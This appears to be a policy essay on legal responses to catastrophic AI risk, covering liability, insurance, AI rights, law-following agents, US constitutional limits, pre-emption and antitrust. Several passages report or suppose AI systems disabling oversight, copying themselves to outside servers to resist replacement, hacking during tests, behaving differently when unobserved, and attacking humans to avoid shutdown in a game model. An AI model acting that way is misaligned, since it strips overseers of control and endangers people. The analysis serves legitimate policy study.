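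Ramakrishnan worries instead that liability discourages companies from looking for danger. If a company tests a model and finds a problem, the results may help a plaintiff prove that the company knew about it. A company already facing ruin might also take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. He suggests extra damages for companies that fail to investigate, and personal liability for directors who don't hire independent evaluators. He still concludes that independent inspectors need legal power to check developers before any harm occurs. In 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, but he now thinks it can't be the main safeguard because highly dangerous capabilities are emerging.

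Weil acknowledges that his scheme works badly if warning shots are rare, which is its biggest problem when the harm is extinction. A system that hid its aims until nobody could stop it might give no warning at all. Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. The E₁ term in his formula is meant to address this, but a jury would have to estimate it too.

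### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power offers an example of insurance against very large accidents. Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private investment in reactors by capping their owners' liability. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, plant owners buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, reactor owners across the country must contribute, bringing the total to more than $16 billion. They owe nothing beyond this, and Congress would have to decide whether to help the remaining victims.

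The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy, while supporters say it guarantees victims compensation that ordinary lawsuits might provide more slowly or not at all. The insurers paid about $71 million after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. An accident like Fukushima, which Japan's government expects to cost well over $100 billion, would far exceed the cap.

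The nuclear industry's shared insurance pool probably made reactors safer. Insurers inspect the plants, and each owner may have to help pay for a competitor's accident, which gives owners a financial reason to care how their competitors behave. After Three Mile Island, the owners set up an institute that evaluates its members' plants. But the federal government also licenses every reactor and can shut it down, so nobody can say how much of the safety record is due to insurance.

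Weil rejects the Price–Anderson Act as a model for AI because its cap on liability removes the incentive to prevent the largest accidents. He also points out that engineers know how to make a reactor safe, while nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. The first objection seems decisive for extinction risk, but the Act's industry pool could be worth copying without the cap. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had to help pay for one another's accidents, each would have a reason to push for common safety standards, and each would understand the others' technology better than an insurer does.

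*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* suggests making the government the insurer of last resort, with developers paying fees in advance according to the risk they create. The government couldn't pay claims after an extinction either, but the fees could still influence developers' choices beforehand. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, from AI Frontiers, describes another way to raise money, the catastrophe bond. Investors put up cash, earn regular payments from the developer, and lose the cash if a defined disaster occurs. This might work for a disaster costing $50 billion, but it can't put a price on extinction, because investors wouldn't demand higher payments for the risk of losing money they wouldn't be alive to spend.

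### Insurers are backing away

Insurers are trying to cover less AI risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites an April report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. A few specialist insurers offer AI cover, but only up to a maximum of $25 million to $50 million per customer.

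OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of insurance cover. At $10 million per death, that would pay for 30 deaths, fewer than the 50 at which a risk starts to count as catastrophic under California law. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop modelled on the Price–Anderson Act, mainly so that ordinary businesses can keep using AI, which is a reasonable aim but a different one from making frontier developers more careful.

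Cyber insurance gives some reason to doubt that insurers would make AI safer. Schwarcz and Wolff explain that insurers had little data on cyberattacks because companies kept most of them secret. Insurers judged their customers by questionnaire and mostly set premiums by revenue or industry, so a company with better security often paid no less. When ransomware attacks surged in 2019 and 2020, insurers were unprepared and doubled or tripled many premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to help companies limit their liability without doing much to reduce the danger, and they prefer the incident reporting in California's SB 53.

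Insurance and liability also depend on each other. Comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), published by LawAI but written in a personal capacity, argued that insurance is unlikely to work without liability. A company that doesn't expect to lose a lawsuit has little reason to insure against one.

### Lawsuits and bills

Courts have started to hear tort claims about general-purpose AI, including several over individual deaths. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's chatbot. A federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed in 2025, and the parties settled it in January 2026 along with four related cases. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide and that OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week. OpenAI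 says it tested the model thoroughly. The estate of a woman killed by her son has also sued, alleging that ChatGPT confirmed his delusions about her.

These cases show that a developer can't count on a judge to throw out a claim because a machine produced the words. They offer little guidance on catastrophe, since any of the companies could pay damages for a single death. But they reveal internal safety decisions, which could help regulators as well as plaintiffs.

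Legislators have moved both toward and away from stricter AI liability. California's AB 316, passed in 2025, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. A bill in Congress, the AI LEAD Act, would let people sue AI developers under rules based on product liability. But the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

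Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would protect developers from liability for disasters such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. The protection would apply only if the developer had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. This would weaken deterrence where it is already weakest, because a company that published its reports but was careless could cause a disaster and owe nothing.

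The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, uses nearly the same thresholds to do the opposite. Developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm from their frontier models. Each developer that contributed to a model could have to pay the full damages and then recover shares from the others. A company that published a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, and developers could not use contracts to pass their liability on to customers.

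The model bill doesn't require insurance, and it generally applies only after a disaster has happened. A developer with $20 billion in assets would still have no more to lose from a million deaths than from 2,000. The bill wouldn't cover a breach like the one at Hugging Face unless the breach seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, so it would miss most of the warning shots that Weil's scheme relies on. Legislators could improve the bill by adding compulsory insurance and a penalty for near misses. A fixed penalty would reflect the risk less accurately than Weil's formula, but juries wouldn't have to estimate the probability of extinction.

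## Legal duties and rights for AI systems

Liability and insurance could do little about an AI system that had copied itself onto servers its developer didn't control, since fining the developer would not stop the system. Some scholars therefore want the law to address AI systems directly. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it reckless to wait for a solution and naive to assume that the legal order will adapt by itself.

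The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving very capable AI systems some of the rights that corporations have. Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors instead propose that developers design AI agents to obey the law, even when users tell them to break it.

### A game in which both sides attack

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Salib and Goldstein, starts with an AGI that is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals somewhat different from people's. This AGI can anticipate what people will do and might win or lose a fight with humanity. The paper sets aside weaker systems, which people can simply switch off, and overwhelmingly powerful ones, which the law can't influence.

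Under present law, an AI system is property. Its owner may delete or retrain it, and has good reason to, because a system that shares 80% of the owner's goals is worth much more to the owner than one that shares 40%. A system with different goals therefore has reason to resist. Because police and courts would take the owner's side, it also has reason to disempower them. The owner gets the benefit of switching the system off, but provoking it endangers everyone.

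The paper models humans and an AI as two players in a game. Each can either attack, by trying to disable the other for good, or leave the other alone. Shutting down or retraining the AI counts as an attack by the humans.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

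If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for humans. Mutual attack is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither player can do better by changing only its own move. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side gets 1,000 when both could have had 3,000.

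The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. They reflect the assumptions that war destroys resources and that attacking is better than being attacked. The paper acknowledges that other assumptions would produce a different game, and says this one was chosen partly because it is the hardest to escape.

### Why threats and a right to exist fail

The law usually punishes violence, but the threat of a fine or criminal penalty provides no further deterrence to an AI system that already expects its owner to delete it, because the system has nothing left to lose.

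A right not to be deleted looks more promising. Humans would then exploit the system's labor instead of trying to destroy it. In one example, the AI gets a payoff of 1,500 if it obeys and 1,000 if it attacks. Humans get 3,500 if they exploit the obedient AI and 3,000 if they leave it alone, so neither side has a reason to change.

This peace is fragile. Humans must keep more than 3,000 and the AI must get more than 1,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to share. In a version of the model where the payoff for a one-sided attack is 3,999 instead of 5,000, no right of this kind can prevent war. The peace also depends on humans continuing to exploit the AI. If they became kinder and left it alone, the AI could gain 5,000 by attacking.

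The AI would have reason to doubt the promise as well. Every concession requires humans to give something up, so they would always be tempted to reverse it. If they expected the AI to become stronger each year, they might attack while they could still win.

### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein would let AGI make contracts, own property and sue people who harm it. A contract not to fight would be unenforceable, so they have in mind ordinary deals, such as designing a vaccine in return for computing time. Property rights would let the system keep what it earned, and the right to sue would stop people from getting better terms by threatening to destroy the system.

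In their model, each deal is worth 3 to each side. An attacker could seize 5,000, but only once, while deals can continue. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, so attacking a willing trading partner is no longer the better choice.

The paper leaves out discounting and says that including it would generally just mean that more deals were needed. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each deal is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, so attacking yields more. With one deal a day, that discount equals about a 30% chance each year that trade will end. Peace therefore requires either much larger gains from each deal or great confidence that trade will last.

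Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium in the new game, because an AI that expects humans to attack should still attack. If trade is worth 10,000 in total to each side, the AI does better by trading when it sees more than a 1 in 6 chance that humans will trade too. If trade is worth only 5,500, that chance has to be more than 2 in 3. The authors want to grant rights early, before systems become dangerous, as a sacrifice that proves people mean to cooperate.

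Rights would also make punishment possible, because a system with money has something to lose. Legislators could ban AI systems from improving their own abilities without human oversight and from buying weapons, and could require them to record how they use computing power. The proposal excludes rights to privacy, reproduction and self-improvement, which could help AI systems gain power quickly or in secret.

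### Whether the peace would last

The argument depends on an AI system keeping roughly the same goals over thousands of deals. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which models learned that systems with different goals would replace them, and some tried to disable oversight or copy themselves to other servers. The models resisted change over a short period, sometimes to pursue a goal that the researchers had just given them. The tests don't show that a goal would survive months of work or another round of training. A system could also run as a million copies. Salib and Goldstein treat copies with identical goals as one player, but a court would need to know which copy owned the money and which owed the debt.

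Humans also have competing interests. Trade with AI systems might benefit humanity as a whole, but a company that had spent billions training a system would rather own the system's work than bargain for it. The company might lobby against AI rights, or decline to build a system that would have them.

It is also unclear why a much stronger AI would keep trading with people. The paper relies on comparative advantage, which it illustrates with a lawyer, Alice, who bills $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but would give up $500 of work. Betty takes an hour and charges $300, so Alice hires her. An AI that was better than people at everything might similarly pay them to look after its servers so that it could use its chips for something it valued more. This works if the AI is short of chips, because people don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, people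 compete with it for that energy, and the paper concedes that the AI would do better to seize the power supply and let them starve.

In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan raised two further problems. The AI might pay wages too low to live on, and explaining a task to a person might take more work for the AI than doing it itself. Salib agreed that both could happen. He also accepted that if both sides could foresee a date in the near future when trade would stop being worthwhile, they would expect war then and so start it now. The scheme therefore works only if the end of trade stays uncertain, although both sides would have good reason to try to predict it.

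Even a lasting peace could leave people with little. In another example from the paper, war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. War is therefore worth 40% of the original resources to each side, and both would prefer an equal split. If the AI had a 95% chance of winning, war would be worth 76% to it and 4% to humans. The two sides could still reach a deal, but humans would get between 4% and 24%.

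Salib and Goldstein argue that granting AI systems rights early is fairly safe because people would probably unite to override those rights if the systems did something terrible. But the plan depends on AI systems trusting that their rights will last, and they have less reason to trust this if people can easily withdraw them. Making the rights hard to withdraw would let a dangerous system keep gathering resources. Salib and Goldstein reply that people would keep the bargain because trade made them rich, which again raises the question of how long trade would last.

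They also argue that rights can't make war more likely, since war is practically certain without them. That last premise matters most, because if people could control misaligned systems in some other way, rights would give resources to a potential enemy with no benefit in return. The proposal makes most sense for systems that developers have failed both to align and to contain.

### Agents that obey the law

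*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) considers AI agents that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts, and so could commit the crimes that people commit with computers. It argues that these agents should refuse to break the law even when their users or owners order them to. It draws on the law of agency, under which an agent has its own duty to obey the law (*The Law-Following AI Framework*, 2025). For example, an employee who commits fraud on the boss's orders is still responsible for it. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that governments should verify that AI agents will obey the law before giving them any official power.

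Murder, theft and hacking are crimes almost everywhere, so an agent that reliably obeyed the law would not set out to kill everyone or break into another company's servers. It would also refuse to help with an illegal coup. Obedience to law would do much less to prevent gradual disempowerment, because each step in handing decisions to AI can be legal. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls obedience to law a lower bound for safety. The paper uses "legal alignment" for this approach and for related ideas, such as teaching AI systems to interpret unclear rules as judges do. Legal alignment does not require giving AI systems rights.

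A developer would first have to decide which country's law an agent should follow, which areas of law matter and how certain the agent's compliance must be. It could then add statutes and court decisions to the training data, write legal duties into the model's instructions, block illegal requests and let the agent look up current law. It would also have to test the agent's behaviour, for example by asking it to write an advertisement and checking for fraudulent claims. Kolt and colleagues want outside researchers to be able to run such tests, and they also suggest official certification for high-risk uses and a system for reporting cases where agents break the law.

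OpenAI's published rules already tell its models to comply with the law, but its agents still broke into Hugging Face during a test of hacking skills. The test was hardly a fair trial of the rule, but the break-in suggests that writing such a rule is easier than getting models to follow it. *The Law-Following AI Framework* argues that alignment research undermines the assumption that developers can make models' obedience last. A model might obey the law in tests and stop when it detects no oversight.

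Salib and Goldstein point out that law-following AI relies on training a system to want to comply, whereas their own plan relies on outside incentives. If developers could reliably train a system to obey the law, they would have solved much of the alignment problem. If they can't, the law-following approach fails for the systems that Salib and Goldstein worry about most.

### Vague, unjust and changing laws

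Much of the law requires people to act reasonably and leaves courts to decide later what that meant. Kolt and colleagues give the example of an AI agent told to "respect privacy" whose user asks it to identify the owners of anonymous social media accounts. The agent could compare similar cases and consider the purpose of the instruction, as a judge would. But a judge hears both sides and the loser can appeal, while an agent might act thousands of times before any court considered the question. It may also be unclear which law applies if the developer is in California, the user in Germany and the victim in Brazil. *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier forum post, proposes that AI systems follow only a defined set of human-made rules, because following every law seems hard and unnecessary.

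An agent that obeyed every law would help to enforce unjust ones. If a government passed a law stripping a minority of its citizenship, an obedient agent in charge of the population register could carry it out overnight, without the clerks who might have refused. Kolt and colleagues accept that breaking the law is sometimes right and that AI systems that never resisted the law would cause problems. But a developer that lets an agent decide which laws are unjust is again relying on the agent's values. A reasonable compromise would let the agent refuse to carry out a law but not lie, sabotage or hack to stop it.

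Kolt and colleagues see an advantage in legislatures and courts updating the law, because developers then don't have to write new rules themselves. This becomes a weakness if AI systems help make the law. An agent that drafted bills or lobbied politicians could loosen its own restrictions without breaking any of them, and officials might not notice that a new exemption in a hacking law covered AI agents. Developers could set a short list of prohibitions, such as bans on killing people or resisting shutdown, that would apply whatever the legislature did. But companies would then choose the most important rules, and Kolt and colleagues prefer law largely because democratic institutions make it.

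### Legal personhood

Some people would make AI systems legal persons as a precaution, in case they are conscious or can suffer. Salib and Goldstein think this is a poor basis for rights because philosophers disagree about what gives a being moral standing and scientists disagree about what consciousness is. They add that the treatment of farm animals suggests people rarely grant rights out of kindness when doing so is a burden. But a precaution doesn't require certainty, and a ban on needless cruelty to AI systems might be only a small burden and wouldn't require full personhood.

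The main objection to legal personhood for AI is that it could shield companies from responsibility. For example, a developer could blame an accident on an AI "person" that owned only $10,000. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts opposed the idea in an open letter, and critics said it would let manufacturers escape responsibility.

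A legislature could avoid this by keeping the developer liable alongside the AI system. But that would give the developer a strong reason to shut down any system that behaved oddly, which is the threat Salib and Goldstein want to remove.

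## Constitutional and institutional limits in the United States

American courts can block a safety order that violates the Constitution or goes further than Congress allowed. Suppose a model still in training copies itself to an outside server, and the Secretary of Commerce orders the company to stop training it for 90 days. If the company sued, its lawyers would raise several of the questions that Arbel and colleagues listed in 2024.

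No federal statute clearly gives the Secretary this power today. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would grant it. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the Secretary could suspend work on a frontier model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day.

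### Speech

The First Amendment's protection of speech can extend to computer code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court held that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech because programmers communicate through code. The court still upheld an order against posting the program because the order targeted what the code did, not any idea it expressed. Such an order is valid if it serves an important purpose and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary.

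Training a model is less like speech than posting a program is, since training is mostly arithmetic done in a data centre. The company could reply that a government that stops a printing press is also only stopping a machine. But in January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that banned TikTok, which 170 million Americans used, unless its Chinese owner sold it. Pausing the training of one unfinished model for 90 days would burden much less speech.

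Scholars disagree about whether a model's output is speech. Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that it isn't, because no person is using it to express their own message. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson think the First Amendment generally covers it, partly because readers have a right to receive information. The Supreme Court has not decided the question. The trial judge in the Character Technologies case was not prepared to treat a chatbot's words as speech at that early stage of the litigation.

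On either view, the order would probably survive if the Secretary based it on the model's escape. It would be less likely to survive if the Secretary objected to what the model might tell people, such as facts about pathogens, because courts review restrictions on content much more strictly.

### Compensation

The company would also call the halt a taking and demand compensation. The closest precedent on stopping a business is *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). In 1942 a federal board had ordered gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could go to more essential work. The Supreme Court held that the government owed the owners nothing because it had not taken possession of the mines. A 90-day halt would likewise leave the company with its chips, data and weights. In 2002 the court also held that a 32-month building ban around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

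An order to delete the weights would be riskier for the government because it would destroy the model's whole value. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court said that a state must normally pay if it leaves land worthless, unless nuisance law already prohibited what the owner wanted to do. It added that owners of other kinds of property should expect more regulation. Richard Epstein, the best-known academic advocate of wider compensation, would make governments pay for many more regulations, but not for stopping an owner from harming others. Even under his approach, whether the government owed compensation would depend on how dangerous the model was.

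If the company won, it would normally get money, perhaps years later, and the halt would stay in place in the meantime. This claim is therefore less of an obstacle than the others to an official trying to prevent a catastrophe, though the possible payout might still make the government's lawyers hesitate.

### Permission from Congress

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress for a decision of vast economic and political significance. The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), but a 2021 case is closer to the AI order. During the pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention banned many evictions. It relied on a 1944 law that allowed measures against the spread of disease and gave examples such as fumigation and pest extermination. The Supreme Court blocked the ban because Congress had not clearly authorised anything so sweeping.

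The Secretary would similarly have to stretch old statutes. Export-control law allowed the government to cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, but it doesn't clearly cover an American company training a model at home. Emergency powers look unpromising too, since the Supreme Court held in February 2026 that a statute on economic emergencies did not authorise President Trump's tariffs. The government's best argument is that stopping one model is much less sweeping than banning evictions nationwide. The government would lose that argument if it stopped the whole industry, and under present statutes it would probably lose even if it stopped only one model.

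Justice Elena Kagan has objected that the doctrine lets judges avoid applying broad language that Congress chose on purpose. Her objection is especially strong for AI, because Congress can't list in advance everything a future model might do.

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the agency would have clear permission to regulate. The company could still argue that Congress had given away too much of its power. This argument rarely succeeds, because Congress only has to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a loosely worded telephone subsidy scheme by six votes to three, though the three dissenters want a stricter test. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk, which is close to California's, is at least as specific as the wording of that scheme.

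Judges used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). A judge would now decide independently whether an AI system that copies itself to another server is "evading the control of its developer" under the bill's definition. Judges would defer more to the Secretary on the science, because the Court told them in a 1983 nuclear waste case to be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

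The bill would restrict officials in other ways. It covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a level that most of the Claude models released in 2026 did not reach, according to Anthropic's chief science officer. Officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. The bill would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, so if a judge struck down an order, the president could not use another statute on the same ground.

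### Whether a state could order the halt

A state would need a new statute to stop AI training, and the statute would have to satisfy the dormant Commerce Clause, which bars states from discriminating against interstate commerce or burdening it excessively. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though nearly all of that pork came from other states.

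Kevin Frazier, writing for the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog Notice & Comment, thinks that decision doesn't cover many of the AI rules states are considering. He argues that the pork law didn't force farmers elsewhere to change their whole production process, whereas a state AI rule might deny a product to all Americans. R Street's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* cites a 1981 case in which the court struck down Iowa's ban on 65-foot trucks, largely because the state couldn't show that they were more dangerous than shorter ones. A state with logs of a model copying itself to another server would have much better evidence of danger.

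California could probably stop a training run in a California data centre, but courts would be much less likely to let it stop one in Texas, so a company could avoid the order by moving the run. The state could instead ban sales in California of models that hadn't undergone certain safety checks, much as its pork law bans sales of pork that doesn't meet the state's animal welfare rules. That would put pressure on companies everywhere, but it wouldn't stop a model that was dangerous before anyone sold it.

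### Pre-emption in December 2026

Congress can override (pre-empt) state AI laws, but it has not done so. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on most of them in May 2025, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Republicans tried to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill that November, as LawAI reported, but this also failed.

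The moratorium might not have survived in court. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that prohibited states from legalising sports betting, because Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state legislatures. David Rubenstein, a law professor at Washburn University, applied this rule to the AI moratorium in Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* (2025), arguing that the moratorium regulated no private conduct. When Congress deregulated airlines, by contrast, it gave them a federal right to set their own fares within a wider federal scheme. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that when Congress has displaced state laws, it has typically replaced them with a federal rule.

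President Trump then tried to act without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a year of attempts, none of which is a statute. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* covers the Colorado lawsuit.

| Federal action | Content | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | Creates a Justice Department task force to sue states; withholds some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws | In effect, but can't cancel a state law |
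| White House framework, March 2026 | Asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard | A recommendation |
| Justice Department joins xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, spring 2026 | Argues that a 2024 law on discrimination by AI violates equal protection | Colorado replaced the law in May before any ruling; litigation over the rest continues |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement, July 2026 | Treats laws like Colorado's as pre-empted where they conflict with federal regulation | Still a proposal |

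The framework also asks Congress not to create a new body to regulate AI, according to Goodwin's *Trump Administration Unveils Its AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that states were increasingly passing AI laws despite federal opposition.

The Colorado case has little bearing on the frontier safety laws, because its equal protection argument is about race, sex and religion. A free speech claim threatens those laws more. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled hate speech and misinformation. An AI company could object in the same way to publishing its views on catastrophic risk, though a requirement to publish a safety plan is easier to defend because the plan describes the company's own procedures.

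Bills in Congress are more likely than lawsuits to displace the state laws. A June draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of models for three years, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The article quotes Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, calling pre-emption a "non-starter". The narrower FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office says the bill targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. Because the bill regulates developers directly, it should pass the *Murphy* test.

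The bill doesn't expressly prevent a state from halting a training run. But a company would argue that a state order without the bill's time limits and hearings undermined the system Congress had designed, and a court might well agree.

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on July 23 (LegiScan, 2026), and the bill will lapse in January if Congress doesn't pass it first. In November Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would leave stricter state laws in force. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the midterms to make a federal standard more likely because Democrats will control both chambers. President Trump could still veto a bill that sets one.

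Rubenstein would welcome a federal minimum that left states free to go further. He argues that nobody has a ready-made plan for regulating AI, so states should try different rules and learn from the results. A company that captures one regulator would also have to deal with the others. He adds that the fight over California's SB 1047 was useful even though the bill failed, because it revealed that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google opposed frontier regulation after they had expressed support in Congress for oversight.

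His argument works well for disclosure and audits. New York and Illinois copied California's law, and Illinois improved on it. The argument is weaker for halting a dangerous model, because a company can move its training to the most permissive state, and people everywhere would suffer if that state's experiment went wrong.

### Agreements to slow down

AI companies could slow down voluntarily, but an agreement to do so might be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts rule against most agreements between competitors to limit output, even if the motive is safety. A company can be fined $100 million, its executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses. Even offering to pause if competitors do the same carries some risk, because the Federal Trade Commission has treated invitations to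 collude as illegal.

The companies argue that they need to coordinate because any company that stops alone loses customers and researchers to the others, while the danger remains. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that in September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for laboratories and countries to cooperate to "pace" the frontier, with more outside observers.

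In *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (The Capitol Forum, 2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout argues that AI companies are using their own warnings to escape existing law. They have asked for a regulator of their own, pre-emption of state laws and immunity from antitrust law. She traces this partly to the internet industry, which since the 1990s has had broad immunity for what users post, and partly to money, since immunity could be worth trillions of dollars. She also thinks people who are good at forecasting catastrophes often know little about how law prevents them.

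Teachout would instead strengthen ordinary law and add safety statutes. She wants more private lawsuits, better protection for whistleblowers, and enforcement by many state attorneys general, so that capturing the federal government would not be enough to block enforcement. She expects the threat of liability to scare off investors before a company builds something catastrophic. She warns that if companies could collude, they would form a cartel immune to that pressure.

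She is right that a company's fear of its own product is a poor reason to exempt it from the law. But investors kept funding OpenAI and Anthropic after the heads of both signed a statement about extinction, which suggests that liability worries investors much less than she expects. Damages also can't deter a company from causing harm far beyond what it could pay. And her plan doesn't adequately address the race between companies, since one that slows down for fear of lawsuits may lose to one that is less afraid.

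Much of what the companies say they want needs no antitrust exemption. Teachout points out that they can already share safety information. They can also lobby together for a mandatory pause, and courts are fairly tolerant of competitors who agree on genuine safety standards, such as how to test whether a model can escape. If Congress ordered every company to stop, their compliance would not be an agreement among competitors.

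Companies would be unwise to agree privately to stop training without protection from antitrust law. The Justice Department can say in advance that it doesn't intend to sue, but state attorneys general and customers could still do so. The Defense Production Act of 1950 is a better model because it lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used it during the pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. It is doubtful whether "national defence" covers slowing down AI, so Congress would do better to pass a narrow exemption for temporary, published limits on training that an agency has approved. The exemption should leave companies liable for any harm they cause and keep the ban on price fixing.

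## Whether attention to extinction crowds out present harms

Some people who study discrimination, surveillance and fraud involving AI think talk of extinction makes those problems harder to fix. Swoboda and colleagues call this the distraction argument. These harms already have victims, such as a tenant rejected by a biased screening system or a girl whose classmates make fake nude pictures of her. Attention to extinction would crowd out present harms if those victims got less legal protection, money or enforcement because lawmakers were busy with superintelligence.

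### What the argument claims

The distraction argument bundles together several claims, which need different evidence:

- People stop caring about present harms. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said in 2024 that focusing on extinction "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now".
- Legislators have too little time for both. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, point out that governments pass only a certain number of laws each year.
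- Money and regulators' staff move from present harms to extinction. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, describe this as a common complaint among AI ethics researchers, who also think the other side is better at recruiting students and getting sympathetic people into influential jobs.
- Companies gain by steering the debate. Calo argues that warning about a hypothetical threat costs AI companies far less than dealing with the harm they already do.

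Richards and colleagues, one of whom is a vice president at Google, add that rules written with extinction in mind may work badly for other problems. For example, limiting the publication of AI models might make it harder for a rogue system to spread, but it could also protect monopolies and make AI less transparent. This objection would hold even if legislators had unlimited time.

Swoboda and colleagues restate the distraction argument as two premises. The first is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies frame the debate around future risks, and leads politicians to write bills about future AI. The second is that these effects distract from present harms.

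They find little evidence for the first premise. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this better than talk of extinction does. Executives were already powerful, and those in the tobacco and energy industries usually played down risks. California's Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed several laws on deepfakes.

They also doubt the second premise, because worrying about one danger from AI can make people look harder at others. The LessWrong post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* makes the same point. But they concede that some distraction is possible. For instance, a regulator might have to choose between removing bias from training data and doing work that would do more to prevent extinction.

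This analysis shows that attention to extinction doesn't have to distract from present harms, but it is weaker evidence that no distraction is happening. Its examples come from 2023 and 2024, before any state had passed a frontier safety law. One author also works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

The claim about companies is hard to test because it is partly about motives. Not all executives emphasise extinction. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention, which is close to the distraction argument. The industry has also fought frontier safety laws. Leading the Future, a political fund, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president. It chose the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act as its first target, so its backers evidently didn't see such laws as a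 harmless diversion.

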